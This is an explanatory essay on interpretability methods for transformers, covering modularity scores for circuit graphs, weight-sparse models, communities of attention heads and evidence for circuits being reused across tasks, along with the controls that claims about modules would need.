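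The profile doesn't test separability, because it records what kind of component a gate reads but not which one. Four heads that each read an earlier head would give the same count whether they all read the same head or four different ones. The profile doesn't test reuse either, because each program learned a single task. The Dyck-2 circuit for mismatched brackets also shows composition within one task.

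### Turning read gates into a graph

The gates contain the information that the profile leaves out. They can be turned into a graph of reads in which every head and MLP is a node, and an edge joins two nodes whenever a gate in one selects the output of the other. The 163 reads come to about 27 per program if the profile covers six programs, and the reads made by MLPs would add more. Leaving out `tokens` and `positions` makes sense because so many heads read them that they would connect almost everything.

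Newman's modularity score, $Q$, measures how well a proposed grouping fits such a graph. It compares the share of edges inside each group with the share we would expect if the edges joined nodes at random and each node kept its number of edges:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the total number of edges, $L_c$ is the number of edges inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in that group, where a node's degree is its number of edges. This version ignores the direction of each read.

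Suppose six components form two triangles, with one edge joining the triangles. There are seven edges, three of them inside each triangle. The degrees in each triangle add up to seven, because two nodes have two edges and the node at the join has three. Treating each triangle as a group gives

$$Q = 2\left(\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right) = 2\left(\frac{3}{7} - \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.36 .$$

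Putting all six components in one group gives 0, and putting each in its own group gives about −0.17.

A high score doesn't always mean that the graph has real groups. For example, a ring of 12 components, each connected only to its two neighbours, is the same all the way around, but cutting it into three arcs of four gives $Q = 3(3/12 - 1/9)$, or about 0.42, which is higher than the score for the two triangles. Sparse graphs often score well because they can easily be cut into pieces without breaking many edges.

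Researchers usually search for the grouping with the highest $Q$. A common method, the Louvain algorithm, moves nodes between groups as long as this raises the score, but its result can change from run to run. To reduce this variation, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) runs the algorithm 100 times, records how often each pair of nodes ends up together, and clusters those frequencies. This makes the groups more stable, but a stable grouping can still score no higher than one found in a random graph.

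### Controls for a claim about modules

The most direct comparison is with a trained program whose gates have been rewired at random. Researchers would replace each gate's choice with a random one from the variables it could have selected, then search again for the best grouping. Repeating this many times would show what scores the design produces without learning. The rewiring has to follow the design's rules, because those rules create some grouping themselves. For example, a numerical head can take its value only from `ones` or an earlier numerical head.

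The random baseline should also have the same number of gates that read tokens and positions as the trained program. Trained programs read these inputs more often than random gates do, so their graphs have fewer edges between components. A trained program could therefore get a higher $Q$ than fully random gates just because its graph is sparser. Unused heads cause a similar problem, so researchers would need to remove them before scoring the graph.

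A single program is not enough to show that training generally produces modules, because training from another random seed may produce different connections. If modules are a general result, programs from several seeds, including the less accurate runs as well as the best one, should all score above their own rewired versions.

A clear group in the graph may have no function of its own. To test this, researchers can disable the group, measure which tasks fail, and compare the damage with that from removing equally many components of the same kinds from the same layers. They cannot run this test across tasks on the published Transformer Programs, because each performs only one task. They could run it on a single program trained both to count and to reverse sequences. If removing one group ruined counting but not reversing, and removing another did the opposite, the groups would be separate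 in function as well as in wiring.

Every head in a Transformer Program is restricted to exactly three inputs, so its sparse reading is not evidence that modularity was learned. The head has three inputs even before training, and still has three if all its gates are replaced with random ones. Only structure beyond what this restriction produces could count as learned.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

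In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed sparsity on a more ordinary transformer. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept a chosen number of the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, so training determined which weights remained. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

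They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than heads. Each is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

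At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models of similar ability. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and deleting them while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance. This is good evidence that compact circuits are possible, but the size difference suggests that ordinary training does not produce them, at least at the level of single neurons and channels.

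The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP produces one signal that marks any opening quote and another that gives its type. A head in layer 10 reads the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the quote and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues also counted the edges connecting the main parts of each circuit to the rest of the network, a rough measure of separability. Even in these models, the circuits for harder tasks are far from isolated. The four main parts of the string circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses nine. A circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string has 100 edges on its attention channels. A circuit that decides whether to close one list or two has 283 on its six channels, and other parts that the researchers left out of their description add 1,217.

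The list circuit also contains a head that reads a quantity as its query, which no Transformer Program allows. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the context, and a later head uses this average as its query to detect a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore use a similar algorithm, but this result gives little evidence about whether they keep it separate from other computations.

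In the sparse models, some nodes still take part in several tasks, especially in the more complex circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an understandable weight need not belong to a single module.

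The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to replace frontier models. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. This is preliminary evidence that parts of a sparse model can correspond to something in a dense one.

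### Communities of heads in ordinary models

In a dense model, which has no gates to turn into edges, researchers can use the strength of each possible connection instead. Wang (2026) calculated composition scores for every connection the layer order allows in seven language models, including those of individual MLP neurons (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*). In GPT-2 small, there are about 630 million such pairs.

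Wang also derived an exact baseline for each pair, which assumes that the directions one component reads are randomly rotated relative to those the other writes. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs differed from this baseline by at least two standard deviations. Some were strongly connected, and others overlapped less than expected by chance. A randomly initialized model stayed at the baseline, while strongly connected pairs appeared in the Pythia models within the first thousand training steps. Training therefore created these connections, a conclusion that the sparse inputs of a Transformer Program cannot support.

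Wang then grouped the heads of GPT-2 small with the Louvain algorithm, using ten random seeds, and found five communities with $Q = 0.283$. We would need scores from randomly wired graphs with similar connection strengths to judge whether this is high. One community contains all five known induction heads and two of the three name-mover heads from the circuit for indirect object identification. Removing this community reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%.

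This removal identifies a function for the community, which the score alone could not do. But a large drop in copying doesn't by itself show that the community only copies, and a boundary between communities doesn't mean that they use separate parts of the residual stream. By combining the scores of all heads, Wang found just two dimensions whose deletion destroyed 82–96% of induction in six models. Researchers might therefore find a function more easily by looking for a few directions that many heads share than by looking for a group of heads.

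The map is built from composition scores, so it shows only which connections the weights permit, not which ones a given input uses. Wang cites Xu (2026), who instead grouped heads that become active together and compared the effect of removing each group with that of removing matched random heads. Groups based on activity are closer to what the model does, but heads can be active together without reading one another's outputs.

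### Circuits that serve several tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that heads are reused across tasks. The paper compares indirect object identification with a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one. The researchers used path patching to select the most important 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads (78%).

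Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with mover heads that copy the answer. In between, the name circuit relies on inhibition heads, while the colour circuit relies on heads that supply the information the mover heads use to find the answer. The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they suppress all the colours without favouring the right one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

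This intervention is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because the mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a date with a later year shares essentially no heads with its circuit for names, so overlap between tasks is not inevitable. They chose the colour task because they expected it to need a similar process to the name task, so two tasks picked at random might share fewer heads.

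More recent work shows that shared components can easily mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLPs with the highest estimated effect. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half the examples, then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

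Removing a task's circuit harmed performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating effects and 5.4 with another. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of components of the same size and composition, so the circuit's components do matter, but they seem to matter for almost every task.

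The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in the two circuits. Circuits that the first method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. This is a reason to be cautious about naming a module after the task that revealed it.

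The newer study's results conflict less than they may seem to with those of Merullo and colleagues, who counted only heads. Most of the components shared across tasks in the newer study were MLPs, and the few shared heads had general-purpose roles. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLPs are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same MLP but use different parts of it.

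When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, the circuits became much more specific to their tasks but less consistent across examples of the same task. With the same threshold, a task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons important for a typical example, compared with 78–89% of the important components when circuits were built from whole components. So whether a model appears to contain separate task circuits depends heavily on the size of the units used to build them.

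Another way to test for reuse is to run one task using only the circuit found for another. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes this functional overlap from structural overlap, the share of edges that two circuits have in common. Two circuits may share few edges and still support each other's tasks. To measure functional overlap, researchers keep the borrowed circuit's activations and replace all others with activations from a corrupted input. The faithfulness score measures how much of the original behaviour remains.

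But one circuit that supports two tasks need not contain a shared mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that a GPT-2 circuit for completing sequences has negative faithfulness on indirect object identification. A circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks has a faithfulness of 0.63 on both. That circuit could contain a separate mechanism for each task, which would make it a poor example of reuse.

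Shared components may also handle the form of the answer rather than the reasoning behind it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) transfers a set of heads from symbolic prompts to prompts in ordinary language and finds that they are partly reused. However, both kinds of prompt require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may be combining evidence, processing the answer, or doing some of each.

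### Composition-oriented heads in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, divide heads by how their activity relates to that of other heads, calling some composition-oriented and others preservation-oriented. This use of "composition" differs from the sense in which one head reads another's output, because the measure doesn't show whether that happens.

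The method records the length of each head's output vector at every step as the model answers ten school mathematics questions. For each pair of heads, it calculates how much information their current values give about their next values and divides this information into parts. Synergy is information that only the two heads together provide. For example, you need to know both of two random bits to tell whether they differ, because either one alone gives no information about this. Redundancy is information that either head provides alone.

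A head's composition score is its average synergy with all other heads, counting only synergy that persists to the next step. Its preservation score is the same average for redundancy. In Qwen3-8B, heads with relatively high composition scores were concentrated in the middle layers, and those with relatively high preservation scores were more common in the outer layers. The pattern was similar but less tidy in other models, with the two kinds of head alternating more in Llama 3.1 8B and a broader, noisier middle region in Gemma 3 12B.

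The researchers also removed heads from Gemma in different orders, leaving its first and last layers intact. Accuracy fell most when they removed composition-oriented heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed preservation-oriented heads first. The score therefore identifies heads that matter for these problems.

It is less clear that those heads integrate information. The method takes the redundancy of two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ about a target $Y$ to be

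$$\mathrm{Red} = \min\{I(Y;X_1),\ I(Y;X_2)\},$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Suppose the target simply consists of two independent bits, and each source supplies one of them. The formula reports one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, even though the sources share nothing and no component has combined them. Reducing each head's output to its length also discards the direction of the vector, which is where most of its content lies.

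Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had already used the same measures in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. The concentration of synergy in the middle layers of Pythia-1B was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the model's design alone doesn't explain it. When they turned the scores into graphs, the redundancy graph was more modular, while the synergy graph had shorter paths between heads. By this measure, the heads whose removal does the most damage belong to the less modular network.

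When Zhang and colleagues removed a layer's output, later layers changed most if that layer was in the middle. The middle layers may form a stage of processing, but much of the later computation depends on them, so a concentration of heads there is not a separable module.

### A complete graph without a complete explanation

The frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues examined are a useful check on all these methods. Each program has 96 heads and MLPs in total, with three gates per head and two per MLP, making 256 gates. Researchers can read every connection directly from the gates, without estimating composition scores or decomposing activations. Even so, Lee and colleagues could not recover the full ranking algorithm.

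The difficulty arises partly because the lookup tables combine results differently on different inputs, so one set of connections can carry out many computations. Also, the classifier reads every variable, so two groups with no edges between them in the graph of reads can still interact when the classifier adds their contributions. In the failures that Lee and colleagues traced, a correct count changed the answer at this addition step. A high $Q$ for the 96 components would not have shown this, because the classifier's weights are not part of the graph.
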